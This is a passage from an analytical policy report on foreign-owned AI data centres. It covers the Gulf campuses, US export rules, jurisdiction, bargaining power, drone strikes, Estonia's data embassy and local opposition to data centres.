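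| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the Emirati campus? | G42 | Published |
| Who operates it? | G42 in partnership with several US companies | Published |
| Who may use its computing? | Giant US cloud companies and approved cloud providers | Published |
| How many chips may the Emirates buy? | The equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year | Reported |
| Who gets them? | One fifth to G42, the rest to US companies on the campus | Reported |
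| What did the Emirates promise? | To cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites | Reported |
| What does Saudi Arabia get? | About 1 gigawatt of computing, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips | Reported |
| Who owns the Emirati land, buildings and chips? | Unclear | Not disclosed |

One concern raised in Just Security is that G42 could own the whole cluster, with American companies holding an exclusive right to rent their part of it. Their landlord would then be a company close to the host country's security services.

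American law requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's limit is about a third of its reported yearly share of 100,000 chips.

By early December 2026 two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity were complete in Abu Dhabi, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Just Security estimated that the full campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or one for every 2 kilowatts. At that rate the finished buildings have room for about 100,000 chips, or 4% of the plan. (Room for chips is not the same as chips.)

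Saudi Arabia seems to have made less progress. Humain and a local developer, DataVolt, had only recently begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October Humain was still looking for a contractor for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). It was having more success with customers, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) mentions an unnamed American customer for 50 megawatts.

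### Territory and nationality

Two governments can claim legal power over the same data centre. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its soil, so the host country can claim power over every data centre there. The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can claim power over a data centre in Abu Dhabi if an American company operates it.

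If Oracle runs a server hall in the UAE, an American court could order it to hand over a customer's files. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, applies to data that an American provider controls, wherever the servers are. If Emirati law forbids the disclosure, Oracle has to break one country's law, and it will probably consider what each government could do to it. Most of its business is in the United States, but Emirati police can enter the server hall. If G42, an Emirati company, ran the hall instead, the United States could no longer claim the data on the grounds that the provider is American, and would have to rely on the conditions attached to its export licences.

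In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues tried to measure how often the operator's nationality gives another government such a claim. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask the same question about 193 countries, then checked the underlying news stories, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries other than the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclose their chip counts, so the researchers used the money invested as a stand-in for computing capacity.

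| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% |
| Host country's own (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value. They account for 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operating outside China account for only 1% of all investment.

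The true American share could be far from 48%. It would be 84% if every unidentified operator were American, and it is 75% among investments with a known operator. But China publishes little about its data centres, and including more Chinese projects would lower the American share. The search question also covered "sovereign" computing projects, which probably tilted the sample towards sites with government involvement and away from ordinary commercial ones. The data also predate the Gulf deals. Adding the $30 billion Stargate UAE to the $360 billion sample as an American-operated project would alone raise the American share from 48% to 52%.

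Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If Americans operate 48% of the rest, the US government has a legal claim to 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the total. That calculation mixes a share of capacity with a share of investment, and a legal claim does not amount to control, as Oracle's dilemma shows. The result is still uncomfortable for host governments, many of which subsidise local data centres to escape foreign jurisdiction and then hire an American company to run them.

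### What each side can do to the other

When a dispute becomes serious, physical and technical control may matter more than legal claims.

| Lever | Held by | Effect | Drawback for whoever uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Host | Stops the computing once backup power runs out | Loses the income and leaves new power plants underused |
| Land, permits and courts | Host | Can block expansion, order disclosure or freeze assets | Frightens other investors |
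| Police and army | Host | Can seize chips or detain staff | Probably ends the supply of new chips |
| Chip supply | US government | Stops expansion and replacement | Does nothing to chips already installed |
| Software and remote access | Operator | Can lock accounts, erase model weights or withhold updates | Cuts off the operator's own customers |
| Skilled staff | Operator | Can leave, so that faults go unrepaired | The host may hire others |

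Control over the electricity supply is the host's strongest peaceful means of influence. At full size, the Emirati campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. No tenant could supply that much itself, so it would depend on the host.

The guest's means of pressure are divided between its government and its companies, which weakens them. Washington decides on export licences, but the companies control the software and employ the engineers. A company with billions of dollars at stake in Abu Dhabi may lobby against the penalty its government wants to impose. Just Security describes American AI companies as powerful diplomatic actors that had persuaded the government to promote sales abroad, and a host can also use their influence on Washington.

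China could give the Gulf states additional leverage by offering to replace American suppliers, but that leverage was weak in 2025. Malaysia's planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips, the first outside China, involved just 3,000 chips, and Just Security expected Chinese production to fall short of China's own demand. That is probably why the Emirates accepted terms that kept Chinese partners out.

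### The American rule on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, US export law let a Chinese company rent an advanced chip in Malaysia over the internet, even though an American company needed a licence to ship the same chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency responsible for the export rules, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

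On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one.

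The rule applies in every country and covers changes in how chips are used. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company, it may need an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule gives the United States a say over whom a foreign-owned data centre may serve in a country that never agreed to the rule. Hosts put similar limits on the use of foreign air bases, but here the supplier imposes the limit on the host. Much of the rule's force comes from the threat to withhold future chips, since BIS cannot easily collect chips from a warehouse in Johor. That threat is serious because operators will need new chips before long. Enforcement will be harder where a Chinese customer rents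 through a company registered elsewhere.

### When the chips can leave

Chips are easier to move than runways, which affects how much a host can demand once a site is running. In the earlier hold-up example, suppose the guest had spent 40 of its 60 on AI chips it could move for free. The most it would pay to stay would then fall from 80 to 40.

A host can reverse this if its customs officers stop the chips at the border. The guest then has to buy new ones, and the limit returns to 80. If the guest thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the limit is 60.

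The limit also depends on the age of the chips, because newer chips quickly make old ones uneconomic. Suppose the chips lose their value evenly over four years and nothing else in the example changes.

| Age of the chips | Value left | Highest rent if the chips can leave | Highest rent if the host would seize them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Two years | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Four years | 0 | 40 | 40 |

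After four years, the foreign owner has to buy new chips wherever it operates, so it loses nothing by abandoning the old ones. The host's threat to seize chips is therefore strongest just after a delivery, so the owner has reason to send them in small batches, and Washington has reason to license them a year at a time. Ageing also helps the host, because if it cuts off the power for a year during a dispute, new chips lose a quarter of their value even if it doesn't seize them.

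Real chips take time and effort to move. Brookings notes that standalone Nvidia processors such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Nvidia's newest systems come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh over a tonne. The guest also could not use the chips while packing them, and might need an American licence to send them to a third country. The true limit in the example would therefore lie between 40 and 80.

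In the Gulf the host also has something to lose, because it pays for much of the infrastructure that cannot be moved. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in November Humain arranged state loans for chips that would use about 25 megawatts and for grid connections that could supply up to 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. If the chips don't arrive, Saudi Arabia will have substations with little to power, so the United States can pressure Saudi Arabia at least as easily as Saudi Arabia can pressure the United States.

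### What the drone strikes cost

None of these bargains protects a data centre from attack by a third country. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, hitting two in the Emirates directly and coming down near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. More than six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers with copies elsewhere had their service interrupted but kept their data.

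In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Being close to the base may help with air defence, but it could also expose the campus to strikes aimed at the base.

Emirati officials have been revising the plan since the attacks, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, and the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete are also under discussion. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

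Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. This would help protect the data from attack and separate it from commercial computing. Under the law of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, so a host that mixes military and commercial computing in one hall puts its commercial tenants at risk. Separating the two would weaken Iran's excuse for the next strike, though Iran could still claim they were housed together, and outsiders would struggle to check.

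The risk of attack also lowers the rent a host can charge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attack destroys the site in the hold-up example, which cost 60 to build, while the rival site is safe. The expected loss is 12. Without this risk, the guest would have paid up to 10 in rent before building. With it, the host would have to pay the guest 2 to come. The host can provide that subsidy as air defences and underground halls. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably stop long waves of cheap drones, and notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's safety.

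### The Gulf or democratic allies?

Brookings also worries about dependence, because countries that host much of America's AI computing could use it as leverage in a crisis. It compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. It adds that America might take on new commitments to defend the data centres. Military bases have had the same effect, since a government that sends troops abroad to protect an ally must then protect the troops too.

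The obvious alternative is to build in allied democracies. The AI company Anthropic has called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security. Cooley's work on bases partly supports the idea, because it suggests that a settled democracy is less likely than a Gulf ruler to break a contract. Most allied democracies are also further from Iran's missiles.

A settled democracy may still refuse a particular use of a facility, as Spain did in 2026. Brookings acknowledges that even close allies have privacy and surveillance laws that may conflict with American interests. Democracies may also build more slowly. In the study of 775 projects, 27% of those in Ireland and 25% of those in France and the Netherlands had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, compared with 12% overall. Malaysia and Pakistan did worse, at 30%, so democracy doesn't fully explain the setbacks.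 The Gulf states have money and energy, and their rulers can commit both at once.

The better choice of host probably depends on what the data centre is used for. The theft of model weights can't be undone, so training the most advanced models abroad requires a host that the guest can trust for many years, which is a strong argument for democratic allies. Data centres that answer ordinary users' questions work better near those users, and the Commerce Department says that nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the Emirates. If the host turned hostile, a company could move this work to other sites, provided it had spare capacity.

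### Would data centres go the way of oil?

Foreign companies found and developed much of the Middle East's oil, and the host governments later took it over. Host governments may well take over data centres too, although the oil takeovers included a failure as well as successes.

Iran nationalised the British-run Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. The company's foreign staff left, the big oil companies refused to buy the oil, and exports almost stopped. Other producers, including Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, replaced the lost supply, and in 1953 a coup with American and British backing removed the prime minister responsible. Saudi Arabia moved more gradually, buying a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in 1973, raising its stake to 60% the next year and owning all of it by 1980. By then oil was scarce, and the American companies preferred to keep buying it and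 providing services. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain", in which the original terms no longer reflect each side's bargaining power once the foreigners have sunk their money and the host has learned the business.

Data centres differ from oilfields because the guest's equipment becomes obsolete. An oilfield keeps producing for decades after a seizure, but seized chips are worth little after a few years, and the host then needs more from the supplier it took them from. Compute also isn't tied to one place, as oil is. For now, a Gulf state that seized American chips would be in Iran's position in 1951, because no other supplier could replace what it had lost. A large Chinese export industry in AI chips would change that, much as new buyers and a tight market did for oil producers in the 1970s.

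The comparison with oil understates the risk of theft and overstates the risk of nationalisation. Iran could not quickly take the Anglo-Iranian company's know-how, but someone with physical access to a data centre might copy a model's weights, which could be worth more than the building. There is less left to nationalise because state-backed companies already lead the Gulf projects, an arrangement close to the one Saudi oil ended up with. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are therefore more likely to ask for better terms than to seize the data centres by force. If G42's reported share of the chips rose from one fifth to two fifths, for example, it would have another 100,000 a year.

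## Can a data centre have the status of an embassy?

Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, in a space that Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's approval. This space was the first data embassy, a data centre or part of one where a treaty or statute protects a foreign state's data or computing from the host's legal reach. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) traces the idea to 2007, when cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites.

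Despite its name, Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, according to *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), from Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés. The two countries wrote a separate treaty that copies many of the convention's protections for buildings and papers but has none for people, so an Estonian technician who committed a crime there could not claim immunity under it.

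### The Estonia–Luxembourg treaty, clause by clause

The two prime ministers signed the treaty in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November by 58 votes to 2. Under Articles 1 and 2, Luxembourg provides the space in full working condition, and Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment inside. The wording also seems to give Luxembourg a say in what equipment Estonia installs.

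Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg may not search or requisition them, and its courts may not seize them to settle a debt. No official, including police, soldiers and judges, may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. A real embassy has no such exception, so in principle even firefighters need the ambassador's consent. The exception is sensible, since a fire would destroy the records, but the treaty doesn't specify who decides whether there is an emergency.

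Luxembourg must protect the space as well as it protects its own (Article 4), which the government took to mean NATO's physical security standards. Estonia's equipment is immune from all legal process (Article 5). The data count as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable, and Estonia may encrypt its communications however it likes (Article 6).

Article 7 forbids any use that conflicts with the treaty's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. But Luxembourg has no right to inspect, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way. If the two governments can't settle a dispute, three arbitrators make a binding decision under Article 8.

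Either country can end the treaty on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg can't identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This part of Article 10 would matter most if another country occupied Estonia, as the Soviet Union did in 1940. Luxembourg might then have to choose between two governments that both claimed the data.

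Estonia planned to store ten priority databases in Luxembourg, including those for the treasury, pensions, businesses and identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*. Luxembourg's government told a parliamentary committee that the site would have no link to the internet, which makes an online attack difficult. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Private companies cannot get this immunity in Luxembourg, so a site owned by an AI company would not qualify.

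### Protection under the host's own law

A Bahraini statute, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, in the translation by Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs, applies to foreign companies as well as governments that use cloud computing services in Bahrain, provided that Bahrain's cabinet has designated both their country and the data centre. The courts and authorities of the customer's own country then have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. If a foreign court issues a final order about that content, Bahrain must enforce it on request.

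The law's broad definition of content includes software, data and any "computational results" that the customer gets from the service, so it would probably cover the weights of a model trained in Bahrain. However, the law protects only content and does not prohibit entering the building or seizing the servers. The provider must also send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of every foreign order it receives.

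Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A hub would be a whole data centre or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. The draft is about hosting in general, and O'Connell notes in *KSA* that it mentions AI only in its title. The table combines DGA Group's summary with Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

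| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose data | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The guest country | The guest country's only | The guest country's |
| Extended | An approved private operator | The operator's own or its customers' | The guest country's |
| Virtual | A local service provider | Foreign customers' | The foreign state's |

A private hub requires a bilateral agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest country, so it would resemble Estonia's arrangement. A virtual hub is closer to Bahrain's.

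Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by late August 2026, when Nighat described it as a draft and Bahrain as the only country to have passed such a law. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the law firm CMS, also describes it as not enacted. Any company that has planned a site around the three hubs is relying on a draft law.

### Why a statute is easier to repeal

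A host can repeal a statute without the foreign customer's consent, and the customer has no claim unless a contract or an investment treaty provides one. With a treaty, the host has to end it in the way it agreed with the other state, and under international law it can't use a change in its own law to excuse a breach. If Luxembourg's parliament repealed its approval of the treaty with Estonia, Luxembourg would still have to give Estonia 24 months' notice, and would face arbitration if it refused.

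Under Bahrain's law, the cabinet can remove a country or a data centre from its list by issuing a regulation, without repealing anything. Protection then lasts another 120 days. That is enough time to copy most files to another country, but short for anyone who owns hardware. If AI chips are useful for four years, 120 days is about a twelfth of their useful life, while Luxembourg's notice period is half of their useful life.

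A statute's one real advantage is speed, since the host can admit many countries under it without negotiating with each. But a guest has to trust the host more, and Cooley's theory of base contracts suggests that this trust is least justified where no independent court or parliament can restrain the ruler. That is a concern with Bahrain's 2018 law, which the king issued by decree.

### Two proposals from 2026

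In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for "digital embassies", a wider term that includes running software and AI abroad as well as storing records. The Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) lists five matters on which host and guest need to trust each other: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. It says guests should be able to encrypt data without giving any intermediary a key, move their work to another provider, and rehearse the move. It also suggests time limits on the protections that stop a host from taking back computing capacity when its own demand rises. The framework is a checklist for negotiators and contains no model treaty.

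The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) appeared the same month. It divides the arrangements into four tiers:

1. keeping a backup of critical data and systems;
2. running essential systems from abroad when those at home fail;
3. continuing to serve citizens when the state's normal administration can't function;
4. using foreign computing that the guest could not build at home.

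Only the first tier is well established. Estonia's treaty belongs there, and a large AI site belongs in the fourth.

Both groups have reasons to favour the idea. The contributors to the Forum's paper include executives of G42, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and the cloud company CoreWeave, which could all sell such services or the equipment and software behind them. G42 already markets "Digital Embassies". The Tony Blair Institute advises governments on technology policy, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, and one of its largest donors is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle. The institute nevertheless admits that nobody knows how many governments would use digital embassies or whether hosting them would pay, and that legal guarantees might not hold under political pressure.

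Nighat is more hostile, arguing that governments may stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud once they have signed an agreement. Even Estonia had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia.

### A court order, a power cut and a police raid

| Event | Estonia's treaty | Bahrain's statute | What protects the guest in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host court orders disclosure or seizure | Bars both | Bars disclosure, but has no rule on seizing servers | Encryption, with the keys at home |
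| The power fails | Luxembourg must provide working premises | No rule | Generators and copies elsewhere |
| The host's police enter | Forbidden except in an emergency | No rule | Encryption, copies, and work that can move |

Legal protection works best against court orders. A judge in Luxembourg would have to refuse a request to seize Estonia's servers, because parliament has approved the treaty. But neither arrangement binds the courts of a third country. Suppose a Swiss company stores files with Amazon in Bahrain. The Forum's paper mentions Switzerland as a country whose law can apply to data in Bahrain. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court could still demand the files from Amazon. If only the Swiss company had the encryption key, Amazon could hand over only encrypted data.

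The law offers little protection against a power cut. Article 6 of Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg guarantees the site the same priority as a diplomatic mission when communications fail, but it doesn't mention electricity. If Luxembourg cut the power deliberately, Estonia could argue that the premises were no longer in working condition and ask for arbitration. Each side would have two months to name an arbitrator, and after three months Estonia could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint any who were still missing. Backup generators would have run out of fuel long before then. Estonia would lose little if its systems at home still worked, since the records in Luxembourg are copies.

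Bahrain's 2018 law did not help either when Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon's operations there in March 2026. Customers had to rely on copies of their data stored elsewhere.

Whether police raid an inviolable site depends on the host's intentions. Inviolability often works. British police waited seven years to arrest Julian Assange while he was inside Ecuador's embassy in London. But in 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran with their government's support. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they remained captive until January 1981. A raid on a data centre would be over much faster, and there might be nobody inside to object or be taken hostage.

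Encryption would stop the police from reading stored records, though not from carrying off the servers. It protects less when the servers are in use, because ordinary computers must decrypt data to process it. If Estonia lost its own data centres and began running its pension system from Luxembourg, the servers there would need access to the keys. The Forum recommends confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted in a computer's memory and only the processor decrypts it. This helps against a dishonest technician with a password but is less reliable against someone who has the hardware. In 2025, researchers broke several versions with cheap devices attached to the memory.

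### A store of records and an AI training site

A model's weights, the most valuable contents of an AI training site, could fit in Estonia's store. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and Euronews also puts Estonia's collection in the terabytes. The guest can therefore copy its weights to safety about as easily as Estonia copies its registers. But it can't copy the hardware, so to resume training elsewhere it would need tens of thousands of spare chips and the power to run them.

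That machinery makes the site a different request to a host. If Estonia's equipment fills ten cabinets that use 10 kilowatts each (an invented but plausible figure), it needs 100 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt cluster like Stargate UAE needs ten thousand times as much. The Forum puts the minimum for a training site at 200 acres, and the largest AI sites may draw up to 5 million gallons of water a day, roughly what a city of 50,000 people uses. Luxembourg could accept Estonia's servers without residents noticing, but a country that accepts a training site has to have enough power and water to supply it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, brought up limits on both power and water at the Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026).

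The military risks also differ. A copy of a land register matters mainly to an enemy trying to stop the guest's government from functioning. Russia attacked Ukrainian government data centres for this reason at the start of its 2022 invasion, so the risk to a host is real. But Estonia can reduce it by hiding the servers, and OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017) reports that their location would stay secret. Nobody can hide a gigawatt campus from satellites. Its chips could also serve the guest's armed forces, which gives an enemy a reason to strike even if there is no war on the guest's own territory. The Tony Blair Institute warns hosts not to assume that their allies' defence guarantees cover a foreign state's systems on their soil.

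These risks affect how much the host should be allowed to know. Luxembourg can do without a right of inspection because a disconnected store of Estonian records can hardly hurt anyone. An AI site could be developing cyberweapons or working for a military customer. Without a right of inspection, the host could estimate the amount of computing from the electricity it supplied, but could not find out what the computing was for. But an inspector who can examine everything can also steal the weights, which the guest fears most, especially if host and guest are rivals. The two sides might agree to let inspectors count the chips and see a list of customers but not connect anything to the machines. Neither Estonia's treaty nor Bahrain's law contains such a procedure.

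## How do communities respond to foreign-owned data centres?

People who live near planned data centres mostly object to the water and electricity the sites would use, the land they would cover and the disruption of building them. Americans object to data centres in their own country for much the same reasons, so foreign ownership can't fully explain the protests elsewhere.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. Such bans apply to American and foreign companies alike.

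Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. This figure overstates national opposition because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which are most likely where opponents are already organised. A better guide is the national survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, which found that 61% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in four months.

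The polling firm Public First attributes the growing opposition partly to worry about AI in general. But Annenberg's respondents were no more negative about AI in the summer than in the spring, so this worry doesn't easily explain the rise. Public First also considers opposition this deep to be uniquely American for now, and found people in Nigeria, Vietnam and India strongly in favour of building more data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). However, people who favour data centres in general may still object to living beside one.

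### Three disputes outside the United States

| | Cerrillos, Chile | Zeewolde, Netherlands | Gelang Patah, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google (American) | Meta (American) | ZData (Chinese) |
| Size | $200 million | 200 megawatts, 166 hectares | About 15 hectares |
| Main objections | Water | Farmland, electricity | Dust, water, closeness to homes |
| Procedure | Environmental permit, then a court case | Council vote, local election, Senate motions | Approval without consultation, then protests |
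| Outcome | Court partly reversed the permit; project halted | Meta withdrew | Construction continued |

Google got its first permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, Santiago, in early 2020. Chile was in a long drought, and the original design needed 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*. The municipality and a group of residents went to court. In February 2022 Google proposed cooling the servers with air instead, and the municipality and 13 residents dropped their case, but one resident continued, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google data center v Evaluation Commission*. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reports that an environmental court told Google in February 2024 to revise its application to account for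 climate change. Google said it would restart the process from scratch, but Grüner and Abril's *Chilean activists block Google AI data center* (November 2025) described the project as halted.

Google's concession satisfied nearly everyone who had sued, but the project still failed because one resident continued the case.

Zeewolde's council approved Meta's plan in December 2021 by 11 votes to 8. The site would have used as much power as a city of 460,000 people, according to DutchNews (2021). The Dutch state owned nearly half of the land, and within about a week the Senate called on the government to suspend the sale (DutchNews' *Senate throws spanner in works of Facebook’s giant data centre plans*, 2021). In the local election the following March, a party that opposed the data centre doubled its seats to ten and won a one-seat majority. Its leader attributed the victory to the data centre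 (NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results*, 2022). Meta withdrew that July. The Netherlands' highest administrative court later annulled the zoning plan, ruling that the council should have doubted whether the plan was feasible (Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt removes zoning permission for Zeewolde land*).

Opponents in Zeewolde had two advantages that Okinawans lack. They could vote out the council that had approved the data centre, and national politicians did not need to overrule them to protect an alliance.

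In Gelang Patah, in the Malaysian state of Johor, residents found out too late to influence the approval. Beijing-based ZData and Japan's NTT bought land beside a housing estate in 2024, and developers levelled a hill there the next year. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor* that neighbours complained of dust, flash floods and cracks in their walls. On 7 February 2026 more than 50 people held Malaysia's first public protest against a data centre, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces backlash as residents protest*. ZData had finished its first phase three days earlier. It blamed the dust on neighbouring plots and said it had spent close to a million ringgit on free car washes, road cleaning and water spraying. The local assemblyman admitted that the state should have consulted residents first.

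The owner's nationality was not among the main complaints in any of these disputes. Johor also allows a rough comparison between owners, because residents there have complained about a 64-megawatt site owned by a joint venture of Malaysian and Singaporean companies. *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that one woman who had bought a new house nearby put it up for sale after pylons went up. A Malaysian developer, Tropicana Firstwide, had to stop work at Gelang Patah for two weeks for breaking environmental conditions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Gelang Patah data centre allays dust, water concerns* (2026). A few interviews can't show that Johor's residents are indifferent to who owns the sites, but residents clearly have other reasons to object.

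### Does the owner's nationality matter?

One experiment does isolate the effect of the operator's nationality. In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) asked Germans which kinds of data centre they would support in their own communities. As in the German study of Chinese investors, the researchers varied several features of each proposal independently, including the operator's nationality. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. Nationality mattered more than any other feature, although local electricity prices and water use also had substantial effects (Heering 2025).

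In a separate part of the experiment, reminding some participants of the case for digital sovereignty (national control over data and computing) barely increased their support for building more data centres. Germans seem to care who runs a data centre, but this concern does not seem to make them want more of them.

Nationality matters a lot in this experiment but little in the three disputes. One possible reason is that the experiment lets people compare operators, whereas voters in Zeewolde could only choose between Meta's data centre and none. Survey respondents also aren't dealing with dust in their homes, so they may pay more attention to the operator's name. The finding that nationality had the largest effect also depends on the options the researchers offered, since a big enough rise in electricity prices would presumably outweigh it. Most likely, nationality affects which data centre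 people would prefer, while local harms determine whether neighbours organise against one.

The result may not apply outside Germany, and it concerns the operator, who may not be the owner. The experiment does not show whether Germans care about who operates a site or who ultimately controls it, so it is unclear whether an American company could gain support by letting a German firm run its site.

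### Few jobs and few foreigners

In the 14-country survey of attitudes to American bases, people were most favourable if a friend or relative had benefited from the base, and those who had personal contact with the troops also tended to have warmer opinions. If both patterns hold for data centres, the centres should win little goodwill in these ways, because they employ so few people.

Apple's $1 billion data centre in Maiden, North Carolina, needed only about 50 full-time staff when Apple announced it in 2009, plus perhaps 250 contractors. To attract it, local officials halved the property tax on its land and buildings and cut the tax on its equipment by 85%. Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti has around 4,000 American personnel and employs roughly 1,000 local workers, and the United States pays the government about $63 million a year in rent. This is a rough comparison because Maiden's data centre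 is domestically owned and much older than today's AI sites, but the difference in staffing is typical.

Such jobs could do little for public opinion. If a data centre employs 300 people in a town of 50,000, and each has 20 close friends or relatives there whom no other employee shares, then 6,000 people, or 12% of the town, are close to an employee. In the earlier example based on the base survey, having a friend or relative who benefited raised the share of positive answers by 17 percentage points. The same effect on 12% of the town would add about 2 points to overall support. With 50 employees, it would add about a third of a point.

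Research cited in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) found that people recognise the need for data centres but consider the jobs they create modest compared with those from other industrial projects. When Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American companies in July 2026, the announcement promised over 5,000 jobs. A total that large probably includes construction workers, most of whom will leave. Critics immediately asked what the country was getting in return, according to GZERO Media (2026).

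Data centres also avoid some of the harm that bases cause. They bring no soldiers, so there are no crimes by off-duty troops and no disputes over which country should try them. But this may reduce opposition less than expected. In the experiment near American bases in South Korea and Japan, information about serious crimes hardly changed residents' views, whereas practical information about daily life was among the most persuasive. Opponents of a data centre have plenty of practical arguments, and few of its neighbours know anyone who works there.

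### What might win people over?

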